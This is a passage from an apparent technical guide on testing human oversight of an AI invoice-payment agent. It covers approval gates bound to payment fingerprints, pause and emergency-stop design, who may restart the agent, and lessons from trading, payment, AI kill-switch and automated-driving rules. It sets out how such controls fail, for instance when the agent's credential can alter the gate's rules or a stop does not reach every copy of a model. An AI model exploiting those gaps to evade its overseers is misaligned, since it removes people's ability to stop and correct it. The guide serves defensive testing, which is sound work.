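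The requirement also has to specify whether the expiry clock for unanswered proposals keeps running during a pause. A proposal made at noon on Monday normally expires two working days later, at noon on Wednesday, in the middle of the pause. If reviewers can still read and decide proposals during a pause, the clock can reasonably keep running. If the pause also closes the approval screen, the clock should stop, or every waiting proposal will expire before anyone can look at it.

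Someone also needs the authority to restart the agent. Gulf News advises companies to agree before an incident on who can stop activity and who can approve a restart, since technical staff know how to disconnect a system but business staff know what an interruption affects. It makes sense to let more people stop the agent than restart it, because a needless stop usually just wastes some time, while an agent restarted before anyone has checked the unfinished orders can pay them twice. The tester should try a restart as an operator without permission to do it. If the company requires someone to confirm the list of unfinished orders first, the tester should also try as an operator who has permission but hasn't confirmed the list.

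Finally, the tester checks that nothing lifts the stop by accident. They restart the servers, install a routine update and wait for the nightly job that renews credentials. The agent should stay stopped throughout. After an emergency stop, the old queue should not resume automatically, because it may have been the reason for the stop. Each unfinished invoice should go through the company's rules again as if it were new.

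### What trading rules require

Securities firms have used automated traders for decades, and regulators have written rules for halting them. In the EU, Article 12 of RTS 6 (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues to which they connect. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The invoice company would need the same information to cancel the helper's orders without cancelling the finance team's.

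The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is often cited for the same purpose, but it requires brokers with market access to have controls that reject orders before they enter the market, for example when an order would exceed a preset credit limit. It doesn't explicitly require brokers to cancel orders already in the market. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so they don't depend on the client whose program is sending the orders. The equivalent for an AI agent is a payment limit at the bank that the agent cannot change.

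The testing duties differ as well. RTS 6 requires a firm to assess and validate its trading systems every year, including stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The firm must also test its business continuity arrangements yearly, and these must allow it to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. Rule 15c3-5 requires a documented review of the controls' effectiveness at least once a year, and the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Neither text requires a drill in which someone cancels all orders halfway through a simulated trading day and counts those that still get through, and "immediately" is not defined in seconds. A company that borrows from these rules should take the cancellation duty from RTS 6 and the independent limit from Rule 15c3-5, and add its own drill.

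### California's plans for the largest models

In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state officials to make recommendations by 16 November on several possible changes to the law. One was to require a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and have an independent verification organization check on an ongoing basis that it works. The order itself doesn't require companies to install one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to maintain the ability to carry out a full shutdown.

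The recommendations appeared in November. They would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can carry out such a shutdown. The recommendations still need the legislature's approval, and the state currently has no power to order a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

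The demand for ongoing verification is well founded, because a stop that worked in September may not reach a server that the company added in October. The harder problem is that a developer's stop may not reach every copy of a model. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in Arabic, describes protocols that developers would prepare with cloud providers for ending training runs, disabling agents and restricting access. It adds that California's experts acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. A developer's drill can therefore cover only the copies the developer controls, and the test report should list them.

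The invoice company doesn't develop frontier models, so the proposed duties wouldn't apply to it, but a shutdown could still affect it. If a developer or the state switches off the model behind the invoice agent in the middle of a batch, the agent can no longer plan, even though the company's operator gave no command. A tester can imitate this by blocking the connection to the model after thirty orders. The queue may go on sending orders that the agent prepared earlier, so the operator should get an alert and a list of the orders the bank has accepted. Some companies set up their agents to switch to a second model when the first is unavailable. The emergency stop then has to cut both connections, because otherwise the software will treat the stop as a technical fault and carry on with the other model.

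## Security tests: who can decide, and what exactly was approved

The functional tests relied on two assumptions, that each decision came from someone entitled to make it and that the gate sent the payment the reviewer had read. Security tests check both assumptions. They cover mistakes as well as fraud, because a payment to the wrong account costs the same whether a criminal or a software fault changed the account number.

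### Six properties to verify

| Property | What the tester should find |
|---|---|
| Only an authorised person can decide | The gate refuses decisions from a colleague without approval rights, a former employee and anyone who hasn't logged in |
| The agent cannot approve its own proposals or change the gate's rules | The agent's credential fails on the decision command, the gate's settings and every record the rules depend on |
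| A decision covers one exact action | The gate refuses an approved payment if any field has changed |
| Nobody can use a decision twice | A second order under the same approval fails, including after the gate restarts |
| The stop works without the agent | The operator's command takes effect while the agent is offline, and the agent's credential can neither block nor lift it |
| Nobody can alter the records unnoticed | A changed or missing entry in a copy of the log sets off an alarm |

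A credential usually either has a permission or lacks it, so trying the same command a hundred times reveals little more than trying it once. Testers learn more by using the agent's own credential to try every command in the gate's API once, and repeating this whenever someone changes the permissions.

The second property also covers data. The gate recognizes a new supplier or a changed bank account by comparing the invoice with the supplier records, so the agent must not be able to edit those records. The rules need protection too. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from the cloud provider AWS, recommends using fixed logic to decide which actions need approval and to check any assessment from a language model.

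*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes approval checkpoints as a function of the harness, the software around the model. The harness may run under the same computer account as the agent's tools, so the tester should confirm that this account can't write to the checkpoint's settings.

### Binding a decision to its content

The simplest gate stores an approval as a note against a proposal number, such as "4417: approved". The note contains no account number, so the gate can't check whether the account has changed since the review. A better gate stores a fingerprint of the payment, a short code that a cryptographic hash function computes from the payment's details. The same details always produce the same code, and with a modern hash function there is no known practical way to find different details that produce the same code.

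Take a €7,200 invoice from a haulage firm whose account number ends in 4471:

1. The gate writes down the payee, full account number, amount, currency and invoice number in a fixed format.
2. It computes the fingerprint, say "a91c" (real ones are much longer), and shows the reviewer the same details.
3. The reviewer approves. The gate stores the fingerprint with the reviewer's name, the time, an expiry time and a number that is valid for one use.
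4. Just before paying, the gate takes the order that is about to go to the bank, writes its details in the same format and computes the fingerprint again.
5. If the fingerprints match and the approval is neither expired nor used, the gate marks it as used and sends the order. Otherwise it refuses.

Suppose someone edits the supplier record ten minutes after the approval, changing the account number to one ending in 9920. The order picks up the new number, its fingerprint changes to "5e07", and the gate blocks the payment. The change may be legitimate, but nobody has approved a payment to that account. The invoice goes back to "waiting" through the same extra step that a lapsed approval would need, and the reviewer sees both account numbers.

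Two design mistakes can make this check useless. In step 4, the gate may compute the second fingerprint from its own stored copy of the proposal instead of the outgoing order. The copy never changes, so the fingerprints always match. The other mistake is in step 1, where the details may include "the account in the supplier record" instead of the account number, and those words stay the same when the record changes. The test catches both mistakes if the tester edits the supplier record, but it could miss them if the tester edits the proposal instead.

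The tester then changes each of the other fields in turn, and also sends some payments through unchanged. If the gate writes "7,200.00" the first time and "7200" the second, it will refuse a payment that nobody has changed.

UT Austin's *Authorization boundaries*, a set of course slides, follows the same order: prepare the exact action, have a person approve its fingerprint, check that nothing has changed, then execute. The slides contrast this with an instruction such as "fix grades and notify everyone", where the agent works out the targets, values and recipients as it goes. A reviewer who approves "pay this month's open invoices" has the same problem, because the list of payments doesn't exist yet and the gate can't fingerprint it.

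### The European payment rule

European payment law has a similar requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) imposes extra security on remote electronic payments because they carry a higher risk of fraud. When the law requires strong authentication of the payer for such a payment, the bank or other payment provider must tie the authentication to that payment. The regulation calls this dynamic linking and defines it in Article 5.

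| What Article 5 requires | Matching test for the invoice agent's gate |
|---|---|
| The payer knows the amount and the payee | The approval screen shows both |
| The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee | Two payments that differ by one cent have different fingerprints |
| The code that the provider accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee | The gate compares the outgoing order with the stored fingerprint |
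| Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code | A changed payment needs a new decision |

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so a fingerprint is only one way to meet such a requirement. It also leaves open to interpretation what identifies a payee. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), records a question to the authority about whether the code may use only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. The invoice company can avoid the issue by using the whole account number, since the fingerprint has the same length however many details go into it.

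For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires a code specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Suppose a reviewer approves €4,000 for one supplier and €8,000 for another. If a fault swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees are still correct, but both suppliers get the wrong sum. The company's fingerprint should therefore cover every line of the batch, and the reviewer should see every line. Another question to the regulator, the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, concerns whether the law requires payers to be shown every line.

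Article 5 binds payment providers and doesn't govern a company's internal approvals. A bank that complies with it can confirm that the company authorised an order, but it usually can't tell whether the right person in the finance team approved the invoice.

### Showing the reviewer the payment that will run

A fingerprint protects only what is in the gate's record. If the approval screen shows something else, the gate will carry out a payment that the reviewer never saw. Guidance for online payments has long addressed this problem. The *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, has the user confirm the transaction details as received by the service that will act on them. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, calls this principle "What You See Is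 What You Sign".

For the invoice agent, this means the payee, account and amount on the screen must come from the record the gate wrote in step 1, not from the agent's summary, which might read "€720 for haulage" for a payment of €7,200. The tester can replace the model with a script that submits twenty proposals whose descriptions don't match their payment details. The screen should show the payment details every time, and the bank's ledger should match those details after approval.

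The reviewer still needs an explanation. AWS considers it a design fault to show only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences. The screen can show the agent's explanation in a separate, clearly labelled area. The usability tests cover whether reviewers believe the explanation too readily.

An approval screen can mislead reviewers even when the data behind it is correct. Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, can pause before an action and pass the action's name and exact values to the company's own application, which has to display them. The tester should look at the screen itself, including on the smallest phone that reviewers use. Good test cases are two suppliers whose long names begin with the same words, and two account numbers that differ only in the middle. If reviewers can approve from an email, the tester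 should run the same tests on the email.

### Who may decide

A shared login called "finance" makes the first property impossible to verify, since the gate can't distinguish an authorised reviewer from a colleague who knows the password. Each reviewer needs a personal login that the agent can't use. The command that releases a payment needs the same protection. In one design that AWS describes, a paused workflow continues only when an approval application returns a token, and the application holds the credentials needed to return it. The tester should check that the agent can't access the token or the credentials.

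Logging in and approving should also be visibly different actions. OWASP reports that banking malware commonly exploits confusion between the two. It recommends telling users clearly what they are approving and requiring separate authorisation for each transaction. In the test, a reviewer who logs in from a notification link should find the invoice still waiting for approval, and one code should not release two invoices.

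Separation of duties means no single person controls a payment from start to finish. The company could require that whoever adds a supplier doesn't approve that supplier's first invoice, and that whoever can change the gate's settings doesn't approve payments. To enforce the first rule, the gate needs a record of who started the process. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft protocol for signed approvals, includes the initiator's identity in what the approver signs. In a small team, these rules may leave nobody to approve an invoice when one colleague is away, so the tester should also test them against a holiday rota.

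For some payments, the company may want two approvals. Suppose there are three reviewers, and each one's login has a 1% chance of being misused in a year. If one approval is enough, the chance that the gate can be misused is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the gate needs two of the three, at least two logins have to be misused, and the chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This assumes that the logins are misused independently, which isn't true if one administrator can reset all three passwords, so the tester should find out who can reset them.

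The tests for two-person approval are short:

- One reviewer approves twice, from two devices. The gate should count one approval.
- One reviewer edits the invoice and then approves it as the second person. The gate should refuse.
- One reviewer approves the original version and another approves a corrected one. Each version should have one approval, so neither payment should go out.

When staff leave, their open sessions may keep working. To test for this, the tester opens an invoice as a reviewer, has an administrator remove that reviewer's approval rights, and then presses "approve" on the screen that is still open. The gate should reject the approval. The company also has to decide what happens to unsent payments that a departing reviewer has already approved. After an ordinary resignation, those approvals can reasonably stand. If the company suspects misuse, all of them should go back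 to "waiting", and the tester should check that someone can do this with one command.

### Standing approvals

Some payments are so regular that reviewing each one wastes time. AWS describes persistent trust grants, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead without a new decision. This is a deliberate exception to the rule against reusing a decision, so other limits have to replace that rule.

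The company might give the agent standing approval to pay up to €6,500 in rent to the landlord's present account once per calendar month until 31 December. If the company grants this on 1 October, the agent can make at most three payments, or €19,500 in total. Without the monthly limit, an agent that sends an order every two seconds could pay out €11.7 million in an hour while keeping each payment within the €6,500 limit.

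| Payment under the standing approval | Expected result |
|---|---|
| €6,500 to the landlord's present account, first this month | Paid |
| €6,500.01 to the same account | Held for a reviewer |
| A second payment in the same month | Held |
| €6,500 to a new account of the same landlord | Held |
| €6,500 on 1 January | Held |
| €6,500 already in the queue when a reviewer revokes the standing approval | Held |

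The test in the last row fails if the gate checks the standing approval only when the payment enters the queue, and not again before it leaves. The tester should also remove the approval rights of the person who granted the approval. A standing approval with no current owner is easy to forget, so the company may want it to lapse or pass to a named colleague.

AWS would limit each grant to a specific command, resource or set of permitted values, and keep a record that auditors can check. High-risk actions should either be ineligible for these grants or need reconfirming at set intervals. AWS counts financial transactions as higher-risk, so the rent would probably need reconfirming, perhaps every three months. AWS rules out wildcard grants, which approve all future actions of one type without further limits, because they remove human oversight of that type.

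The company's general rule on small invoices is also a kind of standing approval, but it has no monthly limit and no expiry date. A company that sets those limits for rent payments should consider whether it wants them for small invoices too.

### Records that reveal changes

If someone can rewrite the log, they can make an unapproved payment look approved. A common protection is to store each log entry's fingerprint in the next entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and a program can detect the mismatch.

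In a copy of the log, the tester changes one amount, deletes an entry from the middle, and then deletes the last entry, running the checking program after each step. The program often misses the last deletion because the remaining chain is still intact. A person with full control of the log could also hide a change by recomputing every fingerprint after it. To catch both kinds of tampering, the system sends the latest fingerprint at regular intervals to a place its administrators can't alter, such as an outside auditor's mailbox, and the checking program compares the log with that fingerprint.

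*EP Authorization Receipts* takes a stricter view of such logs because an outsider has to trust records produced by the party under examination. It proposes a digital signature made with a key that only the approver holds. Anyone with the matching public key can later verify that the approver's key signed this exact payment, but not that the approver read the payment details.

### CHEQ and its successors

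*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a common protocol for confirming an agent's actions. In one example, a banking agent invents an account number and sends money to the wrong place. To prevent this, the protocol lets the person confirm the payment without passing its details through the agent.

With the invoice agent, the process would work roughly as follows. The agent asks the bank to pay €7,200. The bank's policy requires confirmation for this sum, so the bank holds the payment and returns three web addresses. The reviewer's browser uses the first to open a separate confirmation server, where the reviewer logs in. The confirmation server uses the second to fetch the payment details from the bank, including the actual values the bank will use, signed so that nobody can change them on the way. If the reviewer accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and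 returns the details to the bank, which can then pay. The agent gets the result from the third address.

This arrangement binds the decision to its content and gives the reviewer a faithful display. The July 2025 version requires protection against the reuse of old confirmations, but its example contains neither an expiry time nor a single-use number, and the signature format is still "TBD". The reviewer can accept or reject but not modify. Rejections are sent back unsigned, so the protocol gives better evidence of approvals than of rejections. It also relies on the login to verify that the user is human.

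CHEQ never became a standard. Rosenberg and colleagues last revised the draft on 19 October 2025. It expired in April 2026 and is abandoned, at least for now. A buyer should ask any vendor that advertises "CHEQ support" which version its product follows.

Newer drafts address some of these gaps. *EP Authorization Receipts*, revised in August 2026, allows each signed approval to take effect exactly once. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) proposes a short-lived approval that also takes effect only once and includes the text the person saw. The person's device signs the approval with a built-in key, after a check that nobody has tampered with the device. Both are Internet-Drafts that expire in February 2027 unless renewed, so they are more useful as sources of test ideas than as requirements.

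### What OWASP and NIST offer a tester

OWASP's best-known document on AI, its Top 10 for applications built on language models, is a list of risks. The 2026 edition ranks Excessive Agency third (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). The term roughly means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. The list helps a company decide what to worry about, but "avoid excessive agency" is no more testable than "a human must oversee payments". According to the same announcement, the project has also received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help enforce controls while an agent runs.

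OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the better starting point for a test plan. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements that are meant to be testable, such as "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An accompanying wiki suggests audit steps and evidence for each requirement. The most relevant chapters for an approval gate are 5 (access control and identity), 9 (agents) and 12 (logging). The invoice agent belongs at least at the second of the standard's three levels, which covers systems that make consequential decisions. Requirement numbers can change between versions, so the test report should give the version with each number.

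Many companies cite the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, when they describe their human oversight. OWASP classes the framework as risk governance and presents the AISVS as a source of the testable technical controls that such a framework calls for. A supplier who answers a question about the approval gate with "we follow NIST" has described how the company manages risk, but the buyer still needs to see what happened when someone changed the account number after approval.

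## Safety tests: whether intervention comes in time and leaves a safe state

Security tests can show that only authorized people can stop a payment. The company also needs to know whether those people can stop it before the money is gone, and whether stopping it causes damage.

### From harms to tests

Safety testing starts with a list of harms. The invoice agent could cause four main harms: money goes to the wrong recipient, the company pays an invoice twice, a supplier isn't paid, or nobody can tell what the company has paid. The tester then asks what would happen if each control were missing, came too late, did the wrong thing, or was used when it shouldn't be.

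| Control | Missing | Late | Wrong | Used when it should not be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | An unreviewed payment goes to a stranger | The supplier charges interest | The reviewer approves the invoice next to the one they meant | The company pays for goods that never arrived |
| Rejection | The company pays a forged invoice | The money has already left | A genuine invoice stays unpaid instead | A supplier with a valid invoice stops delivering |
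| Modification | The company pays an overcharge | The bank has already paid the original sum | €480 becomes €4,800 | An edit replaces correct bank details |
| Escalation | The company pays a duplicate | The answer comes after the payment | The case goes to someone who can't judge it | Harmless cases take up the finance team's day |
| Pause | Wrong payments continue | More wrong payments leave | The pause stops the alerts but not the agent | Invoices due today stay unpaid |
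| Handoff | Nobody answers the supplier | The deadline for a dispute passes | The team works from an outdated balance | The team takes over a payment in transit and pays it again |
| Emergency stop | A faulty queue empties the account | Part of the money is gone | The stop also blocks the finance team | A healthy batch breaks off with some orders unconfirmed |

These questions resemble those of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that stay in their lane without the driver's help, names STPA as a suitable method. It also names two older ones, failure mode and effects analysis, which works out the consequences of a broken part, and fault tree analysis, which works back from a harm to its possible causes. Under the regulation, manufacturers should work in both directions. A tester who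 starts only from parts will find that the bank connection can break, but may miss that a supplier could stop delivering because a reviewer was too cautious.

To turn a cell into a test, the tester adds a starting situation, a fault to plant and a limit. To test for a late pause, the tester could give the agent twenty €1 invoices to pay, all with the same wrong account number. The test fails if more than two payment orders reach the bank before the pause takes effect. For the last column, the tester uses the control on a healthy system. An emergency stop in the middle of a faultless batch shows how much disruption a false alarm causes. If it loses a day's work, operators are likely to hesitate when the alarm is real.

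The tester has to plant faults to measure how often a failure leads to harm. Srivastava calculates the expected loss from one kind of failure by multiplying the probability of the failure, the probability that it leads to harm despite the controls, and the average size of the harm. Suppose one payment in 1,000 has a wrong account number, the controls miss 30% of these, and each one that gets through costs €900 on average. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.3 × €900, or 27 cents per payment. Safety tests of the controls estimate the 30% miss rate. Only one payment in 1,000 has a natural fault, so a useful estimate would take years without planted ones.

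Regulation 157 requires the approval authority to simulate a fault in at least one unit of the car, but doesn't require simultaneous faults in several units. The invoice company should also test combinations of faults, because a single network failure can disable both the alert and the stop command.

### The timing condition

A person can prevent a harm only if

detection + notice + decision + effect < time until the harm occurs.

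Detection time is how long the system takes to raise an alert, and notice time is how long a person then takes to see it. Decision time is how long that person needs to choose and give a command, and effect time is how long the command takes to work.

On an ordinary day, the invoice agent makes two payments a minute, far fewer than in a batch run. Suppose a fault puts the same wrong account number on every order. The alert takes 30 seconds, the operator needs 90 seconds to see it and respond, and the stop takes 10 seconds. In those 130 seconds, about four more payments follow the first wrong one. If each is at the €5,000 limit, the company has sent €25,000 to the wrong account.

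The company can also start from the loss it can tolerate and calculate how quickly someone must intervene. Srivastava would have it limit how fast, how widely and how long a failure can spread, and detect the failure early enough for a named person to act before the loss exceeds the tolerable amount. If the company can tolerate a loss of €10,000, it can let only two payments go out. The third goes out after 60 seconds, so a chain that takes 130 seconds is too slow.

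Several fixes are possible. The table shows the total number of wrong payments, including the first, when the operator responds in the usual 90 seconds and when the operator is at lunch and needs 15 minutes.

| Arrangement | Response in 90 seconds | Response in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 5 | 32 |
| Alert after 5 seconds instead of 30 | 4 | 31 |
| One payment every two minutes | 2 | 8 |
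| Each payment waits three minutes before it goes to the bank | 0 | 26 |
| Each payment waits an hour | 0 | 0 |

The faster alert helps least because people account for most of the delay. Slowing the agent down works better. A company with 400 invoices a month would hardly notice, although a batch of sixty orders would take two hours instead of two minutes. Holding payments works best here because a supplier with 30-day terms doesn't mind waiting an hour.

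The hold works only if the stop freezes the waiting payments as well as the agent, and the alert covers payments while they wait. Both conditions need testing. If the alert is based only on the bank's ledger, the hold delays both the payments and their detection, so the same number get through. The tester can check the alert by planting a wrong payment and confirming that the alert arrives before the payment is released.

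The time until harm varies too. An instant transfer in euros reaches the recipient within about ten seconds, so an operator with a 130-second chain can't stop the first one. If the bank sends ordinary transfers at 4 p.m. and cancels them on request until then, the operator can stop a payment made at 10 a.m. but possibly not one made at 3:59 p.m. The tester should check the condition separately for each type of payment.

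To measure how long people take to respond, the tester plants a fault in a live drill without telling the operator when, and records the times of the alert, the first sign that someone has seen it, the command and the last order. Some drills should take place during lunch breaks and in the last hour before a holiday. The company then compares its slowest plausible response with the time available, because an average of 90 seconds can include several responses of ten minutes.

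The condition assumes that the system detects the fault. Qin and colleagues also tested their robot software when conditions changed during an action. The robot continued unsafely in every case without the software and in 22.2% of cases with it, and the software's monitoring component had a detection rate of only 61.3%. These figures come from a simulation and don't predict the rate for invoices. But an undetected fault can continue until the next audit, however quickly the stop works. A small overcharge on every invoice is a good test case, since no single payment looks unusual. For such faults, a daily cap on total payments at the bank limits the loss even if nobody notices the problem.

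### When nobody answers

The company also has to choose what happens if the operator never responds. An automatic pause is a sensible choice for an alert about wrong payments. If the pause starts when nobody has acknowledged the alert within two minutes, the chain takes 160 seconds (30 + 120 + 10) even at lunchtime, and six wrong payments leave instead of 32.

When nobody answers a proposal, the company can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake. Paying an €80,000 invoice three days late costs about €66 at 10% annual interest. If a wrong payment could not be recovered, waiting is cheaper when the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.08%. An unreviewed payment to a new supplier is probably riskier than that.

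Leaving an invoice unpaid can still do harm. If a company misses an insurance premium, it may lose its cover, which could cost far more than the premium. Letting the agent pay without a decision would bypass the human approval that the gate is meant to require. The company should instead set an earlier deadline for such invoices and name a second person to ask, or give the agent a limited standing approval.

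Functional tests cover whether the configured timeout works, so the safety test checks what happens after it. In staging, the tester lets nobody log in from Friday afternoon until the Tuesday after a long weekend, and examines the system after an hour, the next morning and at the end. An invoice that could safely wait overnight may have passed its deadline by Tuesday. The tester should then repeat the run with the alert server switched off, because if that server also starts the automatic pause, a crash would disable both the alert and the pause.

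### When stopping does harm

Suppose the agent finds that it has sent €3,000 to a supplier's old account. It recalls the payment and then sends the money to the new account. If an operator stops it between the two steps, the supplier gets nothing, and the finance team may believe that the agent has fixed the mistake.

ISO/IEC define an atomic operation as one that the system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. If the recall and the new payment were a single atomic operation, a stop could never leave one done without the other. The company can't arrange this across two banks, so it needs instead a record of the intended second step that survives the stop and reaches a person. The tester stops the agent after each step of every multi-step job and checks whether someone who wasn't involved can tell from the records what remains to be done.

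Stopping can also be unsafe in physical systems, where there is less time to respond. A car that stops in a motorway lane to avoid a collision may cause one. If an infusion pump stops delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, the patient can be harmed within minutes, so the safer default may be to continue at the last rate a clinician set and sound an alarm. The safe default depends on what the system is doing, and a tester should question any specification that uses the same default for every task.

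### The safe state and the way back

For the invoice agent, a safe state could mean that all of these are true:

- No new order leaves from the agent, its queue or a helper program.
- The company knows for every order whether the bank has accepted it, refused it or never received it.
- The finance team can pay urgent invoices by hand.
- The queue and the log are intact.
- All of this stays true over a long weekend without anyone doing anything.

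Testers can easily overlook whether an intervention leaves a safe state. ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe, so an agent that has stopped with three payment orders unconfirmed isn't yet in a safe state. The tester should therefore record both when the last order leaves and when the status of every order is known. The second time may be hours after the first if the bank confirms payments overnight. Until then, the approval screen should block manual payment of the invoices for the unconfirmed orders, so that nobody pays them twice.

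The stop can also fail. According to ISO/IEC, a system that can't reach its intended state may return to the original one, then try again or stay there. That is reasonable for a failed software update, but after a failed pause it would leave the agent paying invoices. The company therefore needs a stronger second measure, such as withdrawing the agent's access at the bank. The tester blocks the pause command and checks that the second measure starts by itself, or that the operator learns within seconds that they have to start it.

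After stopping the system, the company can't undo completed payments, but it can try to recover the money by asking the bank to recall it or the recipient to return it. A recovery drill might use five wrong payments of €1 each, including one that has already gone to another bank, which refuses the recall. The finance team has to find all five without the tester's help, reclaim each one only once, correct the books, and pay the suppliers who should have received the money. The tester records what is still missing at the end, including bank fees.

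If the agent can compensate, the tester should check that it doesn't reclaim a payment the team has already recalled. Qin and colleagues report successful recovery in 90.7% of cases in the simulated robot trials. A company with a similar rate would need a plan for the other cases, such as having a person take over after one failed attempt.

### Emergency stops on machines

Machine builders have long had standard answers to some of these questions. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories.

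| Category | On a machine | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off immediately | The bank withdraws the agent's access immediately |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and then the power goes off | The agent finishes the current order, checks its status with the bank and then loses access |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The agent pauses but keeps its access |

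Removing the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning for a long time without power, while a motor that is still connected can brake it in seconds. An electromagnet that loses power drops whatever it is carrying.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stop functions, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, and the choice depends on a risk assessment. By analogy, a pause that leaves the agent with a working bank credential can't serve as its emergency stop. The standard also requires the stop to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. Resetting the button must not restart the machine; it may only allow someone to restart it. The stop also can't replace guards and other protective measures, so a good stop button doesn't justify raising the invoice company's €5,000 limit.

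A category 1 stop would leave fewer orders unconfirmed, but it depends on the agent's software working well enough to finish. The company can combine the two categories by giving the agent ten seconds to finish and then having the bank withdraw the agent's access whether or not it has finished. One test should check that a working agent finishes within ten seconds and leaves no unconfirmed orders, and another should check that a script that never finishes loses its access after ten seconds.

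### Takeovers in automated cars

Regulation 157 sets exact times for these principles. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). At first it limited the automated lane-keeping system to 60 km/h. A version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the system must be able to change lanes on its way to a stop.

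When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, which is a visible signal and a sound or vibration. The car keeps driving and must escalate the demand within 4 seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. During the manoeuvre the car should brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. Afterwards the system switches off, the car can't move off without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

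When the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down during the 10-second demand covers 361 metres and then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres are enough. The invoice company could apply the same rule to its agent by setting each deadline as if nobody will answer.

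The regulation also covers drivers who can't respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second, the car must issue a transition demand. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected two separate signs of availability, such as eye blinks and head movements, in the last 30 seconds. It may then give a warning for up to 15 seconds before the demand begins. If the driver fell asleep, the car could take 30 seconds to notice, then give a warning for 15 seconds and a demand for 10. At 130 km/h, it would travel nearly two kilometres before starting the minimum-risk manoeuvre.

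On the test track, the approval authority or its technical service performs or witnesses the tests. The authority selects the test parameters, and because the criteria for passing come from the technical requirements, it can choose a speed or a curve that the manufacturer hasn't rehearsed. It may also create faults deliberately or push the car to the limits of its operating conditions. A checklist covers planned and unplanned transitions, an absent or unbuckled driver, failures, escalation and the minimum-risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre may end only when the driver takes over or the car comes to a standstill. Simulation can add scenarios that are hard to stage, but it can't replace the physical tests.

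UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. One of them, draft Regulation 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice issued on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a co-chair of the drafting group in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits systems that meet too many situations for a fixed list of tests, but it gives outsiders fewer numbers to check, so the invoice company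 will find Regulation 157 the more useful model.

A proposed amendment to the parallel global technical regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*) also replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term emphasises the state the car has to reach, but reaching it may not be enough. The engineering association SAE pointed out in an April 2026 comment on the draft's reporting duties (*ADS*, 2026) that manufacturers wouldn't have to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe place, and that the draft didn't define an unsafe place. An invoice company makes a similar mistake if it records every completed stop as a success without checking the state the stop left.

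### How long drivers need

Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take the wheel, but experiments suggest that it is not enough for all, and that drivers need longer to steer well. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in non-urgent situations. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those who had been reading were slower on average, and their times varied more.

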